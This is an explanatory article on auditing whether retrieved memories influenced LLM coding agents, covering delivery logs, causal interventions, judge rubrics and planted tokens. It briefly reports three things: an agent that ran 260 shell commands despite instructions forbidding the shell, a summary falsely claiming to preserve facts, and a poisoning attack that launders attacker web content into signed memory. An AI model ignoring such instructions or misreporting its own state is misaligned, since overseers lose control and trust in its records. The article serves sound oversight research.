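# Evidence that a retrieved memory influenced a language model's later decision

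## The claim, and the steps from a stored memory to a decision

A language model is a program that takes text as input, computes how likely each possible continuation is, and samples its output from those probabilities. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that can act. The software sends the model a task, the model responds with a command or a request for a tool, and the software carries that out, appends the result to the text, and calls the model again. The model retains nothing between calls, so any information that should carry over must be included in the next input. Many agents therefore have a memory, which is a store outside the model where they write notes in one session and read them in later ones.

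Once an agent has such a store, people want to trace its behaviour to particular notes. A developer may want to know which note led to a bad command, or a security team may want to know whether a planted note did harm. The evidence is usually a log entry showing that the system fetched a note shortly before a decision. This doesn't show whether the decision would have been the same without the note.

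*From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, formally describes an agent as sampling each action from a probability distribution that depends on its standing instructions, its current observation and the memory retrieved for that observation. The formula distinguishes the whole memory store from the small part retrieved at a given step. Working systems have more software between the store and the retrieved memory, so the path from a stored note to an action can fail in more places than the formula shows.

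### A note about a shared database

Suppose a coding agent works on the software of a web shop. In one session, its integration tests fail at random because two of them write to the same database at the same time. The agent stores a memory item, a piece of text it can read later: "Run the integration tests one at a time; they share a database." Three weeks later, in a new session, a developer asks the agent to correct the checkout code and test the change. The agent proposes a test command, which can be serial (one test after another) or parallel (several at once, and faster). The claim is that the memory item influenced this choice.

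Something must first send the memory system a query, such as the text of the developer's request. In retrieval, the system selects items in response, commonly the few closest to the query in wording or meaning. If the request mentions only a rounding error at checkout, the note may rank sixth in a system that returns five items, and so not be retrieved. Such misses are common. In *Causal Memory Policy*, Behnam and Wang (2026) found that the retriever never returned 54% of the memories needed to answer the questions in LongMemEval, a benchmark built on long chat histories, and 67% in LoCoMo, a similar benchmark.

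The read result is the exact text that a memory read returns, and it can differ from the stored item. Some systems return a preview, an index entry or a newly written summary. A preview that stops after "Run the integration tests" leaves out the part that matters. In Anthropic's memory tool for its Claude models, the developer's code produces the text that the model reads.

The read result then goes to the controller, the program that assembles each input, calls the model, and executes or rejects what the model proposes. The controller may shorten the read result to fit a length limit, or drop it. The read result has been delivered only if at least part of it appears in a controller-observed input, the full text that the controller recorded as sent to the model in one call. A note can remain in the store without being delivered. For example, Anthropic says that each session of its coding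 agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes that the agent has written for itself.

The model then produces a proposal from that input, which is an output that asks for an action or recommends a choice. The executed action can differ from the proposal. If a controller forces all tests to run serially, the log of executed commands will match the note even if the model ignored it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where memory files are "context, not enforced configuration" and a developer who wants to block an action must install a separate check that runs before it. The last step is the outcome, which is whether the tests pass or the correction works, often for reasons unrelated to the order of the tests.

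### Two routes into the input

A memory can enter the input either because the controller inserts it or because the model asks for it. Google Cloud's *Memory Bank quickstart with ADK*, a guide to a software kit for building agents, documents a tool for each method. One tool retrieves memories at the start of every turn and places them in the system instruction, the standing text that begins the input. The other retrieves memories only when the model calls it.

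The guide illustrates the inserted kind with a voice assistant in a car. In the first session, the user asks it to fix the temperature. The store is empty, and the assistant asks which temperature the user prefers. The user answers 71 degrees. In the next session, a similar request leads the system to retrieve that preference, and the assistant sets 71 degrees without asking. Most readers will conclude that the memory made the difference, because the dialogue gives a rough comparison between nearly identical requests with and without the memory. The test command example has no such comparison. An assistant is unlikely to guess 71 degrees, but a coding agent may well run its tests serially without ever having seen the note.

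How a memory reaches the model affects how one should read the record. If the model itself searches the store for "integration tests shared database", it had already identified a possible problem, which may have led to both the search and the serial command. Xu, Li and Xu (2026) warn in *Delivered, Not Used* that an action that agrees with a retrieved memory may have been part of the agent's plan before the memory arrived. Insertion by the controller avoids this difficulty, but if the same notes are in every input, the ordinary record contains no decisions made without them to compare with.

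### Seven claims

People often fail to distinguish the several claims that lie between "the agent has a note about this" and "the note helped." The table lists seven of them for the test command, each with a case in which that claim is true and the next one is false.

| Claim | A case where it holds and the next claim fails |
|---|---|
| The store holds the note. | The request concerns a rounding error, and the search returns five other items. |
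| Retrieval selected the note. | The controller shortens the list of results, and the note falls off the end. |
| The note appeared in the model's input. | The agent proposes the parallel command, and nothing in its output takes up the note. |
| The output visibly used the note. | The agent cites the shared database and proposes the serial command, but the project's README file contains the same instruction and would have led to the same proposal. |
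| The note changed the decision. | Any additional note in the input, even one about code formatting, would have tipped the agent towards the serial command. |
| The note changed the decision through its content. | Each test has had its own database since last week, so the serial run only takes longer. |
| The note improved the outcome. | No further claim follows. Here the serial run avoids a collision that would have hidden a real fault. |

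*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) divides the sequence into fewer steps: preservation, access, utilization and behavioural effect. It counts only a net improvement in task performance as an effect. That definition suits a study of whether agents learn, but it is too narrow for a question about influence, because a note that makes an agent fail has also affected it.

How often a delivered memory goes unused depends heavily on the task. Xu and colleagues had a language model judge 8,000 recorded runs of a coding agent and found that 51 to 80% of the relevant items, depending on the memory system, showed no sign of use. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested questions about past conversations and found that the model answered wrongly despite having at least one relevant memory in only 4 to 8% of all questions.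 The two figures have different denominators, and the difference between the tasks probably explains much of the gap. A question about an old conversation can usually be answered only from the memory, while a coding agent can also read the repository. The test command is part of a coding task, so we can't assume that the agent used the memory of it.

Changing a decision is also different from changing it through the memory's content, though this difference is less obvious. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) altered a robot controller's memories, which were arrays of numbers. In one set of tasks, the smallest possible numerical change, together with the procedure for installing it, altered 11.9% of the outcomes. Replacing a stored fact with a different one had no clear additional effect compared with a replacement that kept the fact. The robot performed near chance on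 these tasks and its memory held no text, so the percentage is weak evidence about coding agents. The result does show that behaviour can be sensitive to a memory without any sign that the stored fact is responsible.

A good decision can also precede a bad result. Xu and colleagues' judge found that a memory had helped in 383 runs, but 89 of those runs still failed the task. In 16 runs a memory did harm, and 5 of those succeeded.

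Not every step in the table depends on the one before it. Use means visibly incorporating an item's specific content in an output or action, and a note can change a decision without this. If the test program runs serially by default, an agent that follows the note may type the plain command, and nothing in the output will show that the note played a part. Visible use is therefore evidence that a note influenced a decision, but the lack of it is only weak evidence that the note didn't.

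### Influence as a difference in probability

Because a model's output is a draw, the same input can produce the serial command on one call and the parallel command on the next. Influence therefore has to be a statement about probabilities. For a decision y, a history H and a memory M, it is

influence = P(y | H, do(M present)) − P(y | H, do(M absent)).

Here y is the proposal of the serial command, and H is everything that had happened before the note entered the input: the instructions, the developer's request, and the files the agent had read. The two terms are the probabilities of y with the note and without it. For example, if they were 0.9 and 0.6, the influence would be 0.3. A negative value means the memory made the decision less likely, and zero means it made no difference to that decision in that situation.

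The word "do" comes from causal inference, where it distinguishes intervening from observing. Suppose that, over a month of logs, the agent ran its tests serially far more often in sessions where the system had retrieved the note. The system retrieves the note when a request mentions the database or the integration tests, and those requests may lead a model to choose serial tests even without the note. Behnam and Wang describe this as confounding by the query, because the query affects both what the system retrieves and what the agent does. A plain comparison therefore attributes the query's effect to the memory. It can also make the memory appear to cause failure when a system retrieves most for the hardest tasks.

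Collecting more logs does not solve this problem. If retrieval follows a fixed rule, the same store and query always produce the same selection, so the logs never include the same situation both with and without the note. An experimenter can create the missing case by controlling whether the note is present, regardless of what the retriever would have selected, while keeping the history unchanged.

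An experimenter can delete the note from the store or remove it from the input, and the two interventions may give different results. Behnam and Wang intervene on the store. They define the value of a memory by a subtraction like the one above, with the task score in place of the probability of a decision. They show that, for a given query, the effect of storing a memory is the probability of its retrieval multiplied by its effect once retrieved. A note that the system never retrieves therefore has a value of exactly zero, even if it would have determined the decision had it been retrieved. To test a claim about a memory that an agent did read, the experimenter should intervene on the input.

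"Absent" also needs a definition, and published work uses several. Behnam and Wang replace the removed memory with the next-ranked one, so that the number of retrieved items stays the same. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, compares an answer given with one candidate memory to one given with no memory. Yuan and colleagues also remove all memories, but their prompt for that condition tells the model that it has no access to the conversation and gives it a sentence for saying it doesn't know. That wording could account for part of any difference they measure.

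In the example, each alternative asks something different of the same note:

- Deleting the note shows what its presence adds, including the effect of a slightly longer input.
- If the next-ranked item moves up and happens to read "The test server has eight cores", the comparison sets the note against a hint in favour of parallel tests.
- A neutral replacement has the same format and length but no bearing on the decision, such as "Write the commit messages in the present tense; they feed a changelog."
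- A swap has the same form and points to the opposite decision: "Run the integration tests in parallel; each has its own database."

Replacing a note with a different one can produce a large difference in an agent's decisions even if the original note had no effect. An agent that would have chosen serial tests even without the original note may switch to parallel tests after reading a replacement note in favor of them, in which case the replacement caused the whole difference. The statement "the memory raised the probability by 0.3" is therefore incomplete without a description of what replaced the memory.

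This definition of influence is broader than the everyday sense of "using" a memory, because the note need not be true or helpful. If the tests stopped sharing a database last week and the agent still runs them serially because of the note, the note has influenced it. False notes can even help. Xu and colleagues' judge found ten items whose claims the evidence contradicted but whose advice still moved the task forward, for example because trying a suggested fix revealed the real fault. Yuan and colleagues have a category for answers that changed with memory but became neither more nor less correct. A serial run that takes ten minutes longer and finds the same faults would fall into it.

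The note also doesn't have to be the only cause. The developer's request, the README and the model's habits from training may all make the serial command more likely, and the note can still raise its probability further. But if the README alone is enough to make the agent choose the serial command, removing the note changes nothing, even in a run where the agent quoted the note and followed it. A measured effect of zero therefore doesn't show that the agent ignored the note.

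## Proving what the model read and when

Before asking whether the note changed the agent's choice of test command, an investigator needs to check whether the note's text was in the model's input when the model proposed the command. The evidence has to link the exact text to a specific request, and that request to the response containing the proposal. The log below is an invented example with shortened digests.

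| Time | Event | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | Call 7 returns | The agent asks to search its memory for "integration tests". |
| 14:02:06 | Memory read | Item 17, version 2. Read result: "Run the integration tests one at a time; they share a database." 63 characters, digest 9c41. |
| 14:02:07 | Controller sends call 8 | Message 12, a tool result, holds the text at characters 31 to 93. Digest 9c41. |
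| 14:02:15 | Call 8 returns | The agent edits the rounding function and proposes no test command. |
| 14:02:16 | Controller sends call 9 | Message 12 is unchanged. |
| 14:02:24 | Call 9 returns | Proposal: run the integration tests with one worker. |

The version number is needed because if someone edits item 17 the next day, the item's number alone no longer identifies what the model read. The digest, also called a hash, is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and changing a single character produces a different one. The matching digests therefore show that the memory read and the request contain the same 63 characters. The position shows where those characters are. Without it, an investigator who finds "they share a database" in the input can't tell whether the words came from the note or from a README file the agent opened earlier.

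The calls give the best evidence of time order. A model receives the whole request before it produces any of the response, so the text in call 9's request came before the proposal in its response, even if the clocks were wrong. The time of the memory read is weaker evidence, since a slow search can finish after the program has sent the request. When Xu and colleagues tested Mem0, a widely used memory system, their program waited at most two seconds for the search that precedes each task. A slower search would presumably leave a record that the memory was retrieved, even though the model never received it.

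The log should also keep the calls made before the note arrived, because they may show that the agent had already planned to run the tests serially. It should record later changes to the input as well. If the controller had removed message 12 before call 9, the note could have affected the proposal only through something left over from call 8, such as a plan the agent wrote down after reading the note.

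### Recording at the model interface

MemUse, the system Xu and colleagues used to record and judge their 8,000 runs, collects this evidence with two programs. The memory bridge connects the agent to its memory system and records every creation, update, search and delivery. For each piece of delivered text, it supplies a placement proof containing a digest and either the message that holds the text or a path to its location in the request. The trajectory recorder copies each request as it leaves for the model and each response as it comes back. It checks each proof against the actual request and links the delivery to the call that carried it.

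Recording at this point captures text that an agent's own history may lack. For example, TencentDB Agent Memory, another system in the study, passes the agent's calls through an intermediate program that adds a block of working principles, an index of documents and a catalogue of procedures to every request. The record still shows only what the agent's side sent, not what the model's provider adds or removes after the request arrives.

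MemUse next compares the stored item with the text in the request. Exposure is full if the request contains the complete item, clipped if it contains only the beginning (at least eight characters), and unknown otherwise. The comparison allows for formatting changes, such as added line numbers, but not for paraphrase. A clipped text can be as short as "Run the ", the first eight characters of the test note, so an investigator still has to read it to learn whether the useful part arrived. When exposure is unknown, the language model that later judges the run is given the text in the request but not the stored item, so it can't credit the agent with knowledge the agent may never have received.

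A delivery's consuming step is the first agent step whose input contains it. Only a completed call counts, because if a request carrying the note times out, there is no response to connect the note to.

Some systems insert the same text before every call. Xu and colleagues judge these repeats as one delivery if the items, their order, their positions and their exposure are the same and an earlier copy is still visible. In their runs, 78% of Mem0's deliveries and 88% of TencentDB's were such repeats, so a raw count would greatly exaggerate how often new memory text reached the agent. If the text disappears from the input and later returns, they judge it again, because the agent may have learned other things in the meantime.

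Notes often disappear from the model's input during long sessions. When a conversation approaches the model's length limit, many agents replace older messages with a summary, which is called compaction. The recorder logs these removals and rewrites, and MemUse reconstructs the input of a given call by replaying all the changes in order. A transcript that only adds messages would still contain the note in message 12 long after the model had last received it.

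The memory system's own model calls can also mislead an investigator. Mem0 uses a language model to extract memories from finished conversations, and TencentDB runs similar extractors in the background. The recorder labels these calls and keeps them out of the sequence of agent steps. Without the labels, someone searching a day's requests for the test note might find it in an extractor's call, even though extractors don't choose test commands.

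### Gaps in the record

Xu and colleagues count a delivery as unassessable if they can't attach it to a completed agent step. Other failures lead them to exclude every delivery in the run that has such a step:

- A placement proof is missing, duplicated or inconsistent with the request.
- The memory text occurs more than once in its message, or nothing separates it from the surrounding text.
- The input of a call that carried a memory is missing or has gaps.

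The rules exclude the whole run because all its deliveries share one history. If a message before call 8 is missing, it might have contained the same instruction to run the tests serially, in which case the note gave the agent no new information. The rules are strict but workable, since no deliveries remained in the error class in the final data.

An investigator who only wants to establish that the model received the note can be more lenient. Two copies in one message still prove that it did, although they make it harder to work out what the input would have been without the note. A missing request is more serious, because a retrieval log can't replace it.

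### Stores, indexes and summaries

*Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026) shows that the contents of a memory store are poor evidence of what an agent read. In one experiment, a coding agent had to add a feature to Apache Camel, a large open-source project. Saha put four relevant notes in the agent's store, connected tools for searching it, and included guidance on using them. The agent completed the task in 114 turns without calling the memory tools. In two other runs, small programs attached to the agent inserted memory text automatically. All three runs started with identical stores, so the stores could not show which agents had received memory text.

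Saha concludes that agents don't consult memory voluntarily, but the seeded comparison rests on one run. In the MemUse study, agents had to request MemGovern's cards to read them, and they received some in at least 73% of runs. The prompt recommended a search at a particular point in the task, which may account for much of the difference from Saha's result. An investigator still has to establish from the record whether a given agent consulted its store.

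The memory system automatically inserted an index of the notes when the session began, but a length limit cut one of the four notes from it. An index may also contain only titles, so a log could correctly record that item 17 was delivered even though the model had read only its title, "Integration tests".

The agent's transcript was also incomplete. It contained the text inserted at the start of a session, but not the text inserted when the user submitted a prompt or just before the agent used a tool. For those insertions, Saha relied on the memory program's own log, which records what the program handed over but doesn't confirm what the request contained. One run supplied stronger evidence, because the agent's first three tool calls asked for exactly the three note identifiers in the index, and it had no other way to get them. In another run, a program on the path to the model inserted the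 notes. That program counted five insertions, but the memory program's log had six. Saha suspects that the extra one came from a test before launch, but no longer has the log needed to check.

Summaries can be wrong about their own contents. In a second experiment, Saha showed an agent with no separate memory ten made-up facts once, in a file that then disappeared, and forced its conversation through 108 compactions. Of the 108 summaries, 106 contained none of the facts. The experiment used a small model and counted only exact matches, though Saha's spot checks found no paraphrases. In a pilot, one summary included the statement "Maintained all 10 DECAY-FACTS" but contained none of them. A log entry recording that a summary preserved the test note would therefore be poor evidence, and the investigator needs the summary's text.

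### Archives of the exact input

The remedy is to save the input exactly as the model received it. The execution record in *RINI* (2026), a study of scientific proposals written by language models, stores the input as it stood after formatting and truncation. A copy made before truncation could contain a note that the model never received. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) saves the request and response of every call in append-only records, so each input stays linked to the output it produced.

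*ConflictGuide* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why the archive of inputs has to be separate from the rest of the record. Its coding agent repeatedly edits the code of a machine-learning model. The controller saves the exact rendered input before each call to the agent, and no hidden conversation carries over between rounds. The controller also keeps a ledger of every attempted edit, with its parent version, its measurements and the decision to keep or reject it.

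The ledger can contain information that the agent never saw. In one arm of the experiment, the evaluator could compute additional measurements so that both arms used the same amount of computation, but the controller hid these measurements from the agent. Someone with only the ledger might infer that the agent had used them, but the archived inputs would show that the agent never received them.

An input saved before a call still needs a matching response, because the saved input doesn't by itself show that an edit followed from it. If the service fails before the agent has produced a candidate edit, the controller tries again. Most of these experiments used Claude Code as the agent. Claude Code is itself a program that adds its own instructions and file contents before it calls the model, so a record of what it received is less complete than a record of what it sent to the model.

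### Hashes and signatures

Hashes and digital signatures make a record harder to falsify. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs every memory entry, and the signature covers the entry's text, its writer, the time, a hash of the source data and a hash of the context in which the agent wrote it. It also adds each entry to a Merkle log, which computes one combined hash from all the entries, so altering an old entry changes that hash. Deleting an entry adds a marker and leaves the original log record in place.

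If the signature on the test note is valid, the holder of the agent's key signed exactly that text and nobody has altered it since. The signature is not evidence that the tests share a database or of where the agent got that idea. Ouyang and Hou describe an attack in which the agent summarises an attacker's misleading material from a web page, and the summary enters the store under the agent's own genuine signature. In their simulated tests, a defence that checked only signatures failed against this attack.

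To deal with it, they record which earlier entries each new entry derives from. Their simplest method links each new entry to every entry that was in the context when the agent wrote it. Such a link shows only that the older text was available, so it has the same weakness as delivery evidence. Their other methods weight each link by the older entry's estimated contribution, and one of these methods uses a second language model to make the estimate.

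A hash's value as evidence also depends on which text was hashed. If a controller computes the digest of the test note and then cuts the note from the request, the digest still matches the stored copy. The digest is evidence of delivery only if it also matches text in the request. A hash of an entire input can confirm a surviving copy, but an investigator can't reconstruct the input from it. With only hashes, the investigator can't search the input for another copy of the advice or rerun the call.

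### What delivery and its absence establish

In the invented log, the note's text is in the requests for calls 8 and 9, and the proposal is in the response to call 9. The model received the note before it wrote the proposal, so the note could have influenced the proposal, but this evidence can't be used to estimate how much difference the note made.

If the record is complete and none of the requests up to call 9 contains any text from the note, then the note didn't influence the proposal by being read in that session. But the same content may still have reached the model through a file, an earlier turn of the conversation or another memory item.

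In both of Saha's experiments, the agent got information by reading files. When the index left out one of the four notes, the agent found the same information in the code. In the compaction experiment, the agent without a memory reproduced all ten facts in its final report, although the last summary contained none of them. It had searched for the facts in the session files that the agent software keeps on disk and copied them. The agent ran 260 shell commands, even though every phase of the task came with an instruction not to use the shell.

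An instruction not to read something is weak evidence that an agent didn't read it. The research agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* uses a separate configuration directory, which keeps its human supervisor's memories and earlier conversations out of view. Its instructions also forbid it to read the directories of earlier runs, but nothing blocks access to them. To rule out that the agent read those directories, an investigator would have to check which files it opened.

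Earlier turns and other items can still contain information that someone believes was deleted. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after a user asks a memory system to forget a fact, and scored the text sent to the model separately from the model's answer. The requests described the fact without identifying the messages that contained it. When a system sent the whole past conversation with each question, the text still included the value in 46 test questions, but the model repeated it in only 4 answers, so checking answers alone would have missed most of these cases. With Mem0, the value reached the model in 18 questions and appeared in 17 answers. The ordinary update step had kept the value, and the study's connection to Mem0 could delete only by message identifier, so this result describes that configuration and not everything Mem0 can do. In the paper's own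 system, deletion doesn't remove the fact from older snapshots, cached responses or run logs.

An independent instruction in the README file doesn't derive from item 17, so it wouldn't support the original claim. But if another item summarizes item 17, then item 17 may have influenced the proposal even though none of its own words appeared in the input. Exact text matching can't detect this. An investigator would also need a record of each summary's sources and would have to check the inputs for paraphrases of the advice.

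## What a record of the run can show by itself

Once an investigator knows that the note reached the model, they can search the same record for signs that the agent used it. A specific match is better evidence than the serial command alone, which is weak. For example, if the agent adds the comment "shared database" to its command, and nothing else in its input mentioned a shared database, the comment probably came from the note.

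To make this argument about the invented log, the investigator removes the note's 63 characters from the input of call 8, the first input that contained the note. This leaves the developer's request, the standing instructions, the files the agent had opened and any other memories. The investigator then works out what the note adds to this text and looks for that content in the agent's later actions.

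### Comparing the note with what was already visible

Xu and colleagues turned this comparison into written rules for MemUse. A language model acts as the judge, using one tool to search the record and another to open parts of it. It rates each delivered item for relevance, accuracy, novelty, use and consequences.

Whether a retrieved memory is novel depends on the rest of the input. It is novel if it adds information missing from that input, confirming if it settles a question the agent had raised, and redundant if it repeats something already established. If the judge can't see some of the earlier material, the memory's novelty is undetermined.

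MemUse calls its rating of use "influence", although the rating doesn't compare probabilities. It has five values:

- **Acted on:** the agent carries out an action that uses content only the item supplied, explicitly credits the item for an action, or drops a recorded plan for the item's plan immediately after receiving it.
- **Selected:** the item, usually a preview, only led the agent to open a fuller version of the same memory.
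- **Referenced:** the agent mentions or quotes the item, but the record doesn't connect it to an action.
- **None:** the judge read every step in which the agent could have used the item and found no sign of use.
- **Undetermined:** an action matches both the item and an earlier source, and the record doesn't separate them, or the judge couldn't read enough to decide.

In the example given to the judge, the agent receives a memory containing advice to add a delay between network retries, and then adds one. The rating depends on what the agent had written before it received the memory. The same rules give the following ratings for the test note if the agent runs the serial command each time without mentioning the note.

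| What the record contains before the note arrives | Novelty | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes that the tests share a database and that it will run them serially. | Redundant | None |
| The agent asks whether the tests can safely run in parallel. | Confirming | Undetermined |
| The agent has opened a README with the same instruction but hasn't acted on it. | Redundant | Undetermined |
| The agent has read the test files, which mention neither the order nor the database. | Novel | Acted on |

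The agent behaves the same way after the note in all four rows, so an investigator who kept only the later part of the record couldn't tell the cases apart.

The ratings do not measure how much a note changed the probability of an action, so they can overstate or understate its influence. In the last row, the agent might have run the tests serially without the note, but the note still counts as acted on under the rules, even if a capable agent could have worked out the same content for itself. In the first row, the note is not credited because the earlier plan explains the command. But agents sometimes abandon their plans, and the note may have made this agent more likely to keep to its plan.

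The wording of a search can also affect the rating. In the invented log, the agent searched for "integration tests", which raises no question about their order. If it had searched for "can integration tests run in parallel", MemUse would treat the query as an open question and rate the serial command undetermined, because the agent would have been considering the issue before it read the answer.

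The judge also needs a specific detail that links the action to the item, because coding agents already do what generic advice such as "run the tests before you finish" tells them to do. A decision counts only if the agent carries it out. If an agent recommends a serial run to the developer and then stops, the note may have influenced the recommendation, but MemUse wouldn't count the note as acted on.

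### Which actions a memory can claim

In the log, the first response after the note edits the rounding function, and the test command comes one call later. Such delays are common, so MemUse gives each item a credit window, the set of steps whose actions the judge may attribute to that item. The window opens at the first step whose input contains the item and normally lasts until the end of the run.

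The window closes earlier if a later delivery of the same memory replaces the current one. Suppose call 8 contains only the preview "Run the integration tests", and the agent opens the full note in time for call 12. The preview's window ends with call 11, and actions from call 12 onwards can be attributed to the full note. A repeated copy that adds nothing to one still in view gets an empty window, so that the same action isn't attributed to both copies. If the controller removes the note from the input, the window stays open, because the agent may still act on what it read earlier. The judge follows the consequences of an action to the end of the run, even after the window has closed.

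These windows are a rule for assigning credit. If the preview had already inclined the agent towards serial tests, and the agent ran them only after opening the full note, the full note would get the credit for the content the two versions share. The rule avoids double counting, but it doesn't measure how much each version contributed.

### Results from 8,000 coding runs

Xu and colleagues applied these rules to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 Python projects, with automated tests that check the agent's solution. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and worked through the tasks in a fixed order so that later tasks could draw on memories of earlier ones. MemGovern, one of the three memory systems, provides a fixed collection of cards about past software repairs. The other two, Mem0 and TencentDB, create memories as the agent works. Mem0 ran in two configurations, one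 of which added a memory shared between projects, but the agent never queried the shared memory, so the two were effectively the same. The agent attempted every task four times with each of the four configurations, for a total of 8,000 runs, and completed another 2,000 runs without memory.

Without memory, the agent solved an average of 73.0% of the tasks over four passes, which ranged from 71.8 to 75.0%. With memory, it solved between 72.7 and 73.4%, depending on the configuration. The judge's ratings varied much more.

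| Memory system | Items judged | Acted on | Helped | Harmed | No effect | Effect undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 21,270 | 112 | 84 | 10 | 3 | 15 |
| Mem0, both configurations | 93,624 | 281 | 194 | 4 | 17 | 66 |
| TencentDB | 57,300 | 321 | 143 | 2 | 44 | 132 |
| Total | 172,194 | 714 | 421 | 16 | 64 | 213 |

The agent acted on about 0.4% of the judged items. Most of the others were irrelevant to the task. Most of the relevant items also went unused, but only partly because they repeated information the agent already had. In MemGovern and Mem0, about half of these unused items contained new information, and in TencentDB 90% did.

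When the agent did act on an item, the judge found benefit far more often than harm, by 421 to 16. That ratio excludes the 30% of cases in which the judge couldn't determine the effect. "No effect" here means that the agent used the item, but the resulting action made no difference and added no work. In 52% of the cases, the agent first acted on the item at a later step than the one that delivered it, so an investigator who examined only the next response would have missed them. In 11% of the cases, the agent first acted on the item at least five steps later.

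The reliability of these numbers depends on the judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its input included the reference patch (the accepted solution) for each task, but not whether the agent's own solution had passed. The judge could use the patch to rate relevance and accuracy, but it had to rate use and effect from recorded actions. MemUse can run without a reference patch, but these results don't show how well it works without one.

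Software checks made the judge open the evidence required for each rating. In 627 cases, the judge tried to rate an item as unused, merely referenced or merely selected before it had read the whole credit window. The checks made it read the rest, but this rarely changed the rating. That suggests the judge didn't overlook much, but it doesn't show that the judge interpreted the evidence correctly. Xu and colleagues report that they haven't measured its agreement with human judges.

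A record of the run is especially hard to interpret when a memory comes from the same problem that the agent is solving. Xu and colleagues found that some MemGovern cards summarised earlier attempts to fix the benchmark's bugs, and three such cards accounted for 7 of the 84 beneficial items. A good card, the reference patch and a competent agent's own solution may all contain the same repair, in which case a resemblance between the card and the agent's edit is weaker evidence of copying than it would be for an unusual repair.

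### Values, footprints and matching passages

An investigator can search the record for a remembered value instead of asking a judge to interpret the whole run. In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built tasks in which an agent learns a fact in one session and needs it in a later one. For example, a customer agrees to a partial refund, revises the amount in another session, and then asks the agent to pay it without stating the amount. If the memory system retrieved the correct value, a program checks whether that value appears in the agent's tool calls.

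A system that retrieved past text by similarity of meaning gave the agent the correct updated value in 55 of the hardest tasks, and the agent acted on it in 30 of those. Mishra and Mishra call the share in which it didn't, 45%, the ignore rate. These runs used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so the percentage may not apply to current models.

"Ignore" covers several kinds of behaviour. When the retrieved text contained both the old and the new amount, the agent sometimes used the old one, so a memory did determine the action, but it was the wrong memory. The program also missed values that the agent had reformatted. A human who checked 100 cases agreed with the program on 93 and found a use it had missed in each of the other seven. The true ignore rate is therefore probably somewhat lower.

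In a spot check, Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, quoted the remembered refund amounts but declined to pay and requested a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claim. A search of the tool calls would count the memory as ignored, even though the model gave the memory's doubtful origin as its reason for refusing.

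In *MemCalib*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use three levels of influence instead of classing a memory as used or ignored. They divide each memory into single statements and rate the footprint each one leaves in the response. Ignore means the statement leaves no specific footprint, Bound means it gives limited support to part of the answer, and Control means it determines an important conclusion, constraint or recommendation. If an agent proposes the parallel command but warns that the shared database might cause failures, the statement about the database has a Bound footprint. If the agent proposes the serial command for that reason, the footprint is Control.

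The benchmark assigns each statement an appropriate level and compares it with the level that a language model judge finds in the response. On 1,500 test questions about health, coding and general assistance, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, but only 28% of its responses gave every statement the right level. At least one statement had too much effect in 53% of its responses, and at least one had too little in 36%. A human agreed with the judge on 96.7% of 150 ratings, and most disagreements were between the levels Bound and Control.

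That is better validation than MemUse has, but for an easier task. The judge compares a single response with a written description of what each level would look like, while MemUse's judge must follow a long run and rule out earlier sources. Cao and colleagues also make sure that the question doesn't contain the remembered information. The model may still know it from training, especially in health, so a Control footprint shows that the answer depends on a statement of that content, but not that the memory supplied it.

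In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues match passages to find out whether a memory caused a privacy leak or another unsafe response. Under their rubric, a judge can attribute a response to memory only if it contains an unsafe passage that is absent from the current request and matches a passage in the retrieved memory, which the judge must quote. Unclear cases count as not caused by memory. In one example, a student asks a university's assistant about a course substitution, and the assistant requests the syllabus for "CSIS-240", a course code that appears in a retrieved email but not in the student's message.

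The course code is good evidence because the assistant would have been unlikely to produce it by chance. Other matches were less reliable. The judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, labelled 161 responses as violations caused by memory, and a human reviewer rejected 80 of them. The reviewer found no cases that the judge had missed. The reviewer checked the whole label, which also required a paired response without memory to be safe, so not all the errors came from matching passages. Many occurred because the judge mistook ordinary office work for a violation.

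Some of the errors did concern the match itself. In one case, the judge flagged a response for leaking information about a patient called Thomas Davis, who didn't appear in the response. In another, it attributed a patient's name to memory when the name was already in the incoming email. A text search could have caught both mistakes. When a judge quotes a passage as evidence, an investigator should use a program to check that the passage appears in the cited place and nowhere in the earlier input.

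### Planting a random token

A match is much stronger evidence if the memory contains something that nobody could guess. *DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) plants random markers in a coding agent's early sessions. For example, a reviewer says that all future exports from a module must contain a particular marker. Neither the later task nor the files available to the agent contain the marker, but the agent must reproduce it exactly to pass.

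The chance of guessing such a marker is easy to calculate. Suppose, as an invented example, that the test note ends with "label the run 7f3a9c1e". Each of the eight characters is drawn at random from 16 possibilities, so the chance that one guess is right is

1 / 16⁸ = 1 / 4,294,967,296,

or about one in 4.3 billion. Even an agent that tried 100,000 different labels would succeed only about once in 43,000 attempts. If the label appears in the test command, guessing is not a serious explanation.

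The serial command is much weaker evidence than the label that the agent read the note. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent runs a serial command with probability 0.9 if it has read the note and 0.6 if it hasn't, and that the investigator initially thinks the two cases equally likely. Seeing a serial command raises the probability that the agent read the note from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. Seeing the label makes it practically certain, even if agents that read the note copy the label only half the time.

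The calculation rules out guessing, but the agent could still have found the token in a log file, another memory or the answer key. The agent in Saha's compaction experiment recovered its facts from session files on disk, and could have copied a random token from them just as easily. Singh keeps the hidden tests and reference solutions out of the agent's container, but doesn't claim to have isolated it from the network. A tester should also generate a new token for each run. Mishra and Mishra found in early trials that identical values in different tasks let information leak between them, and afterwards made the values unique within each series of sessions.

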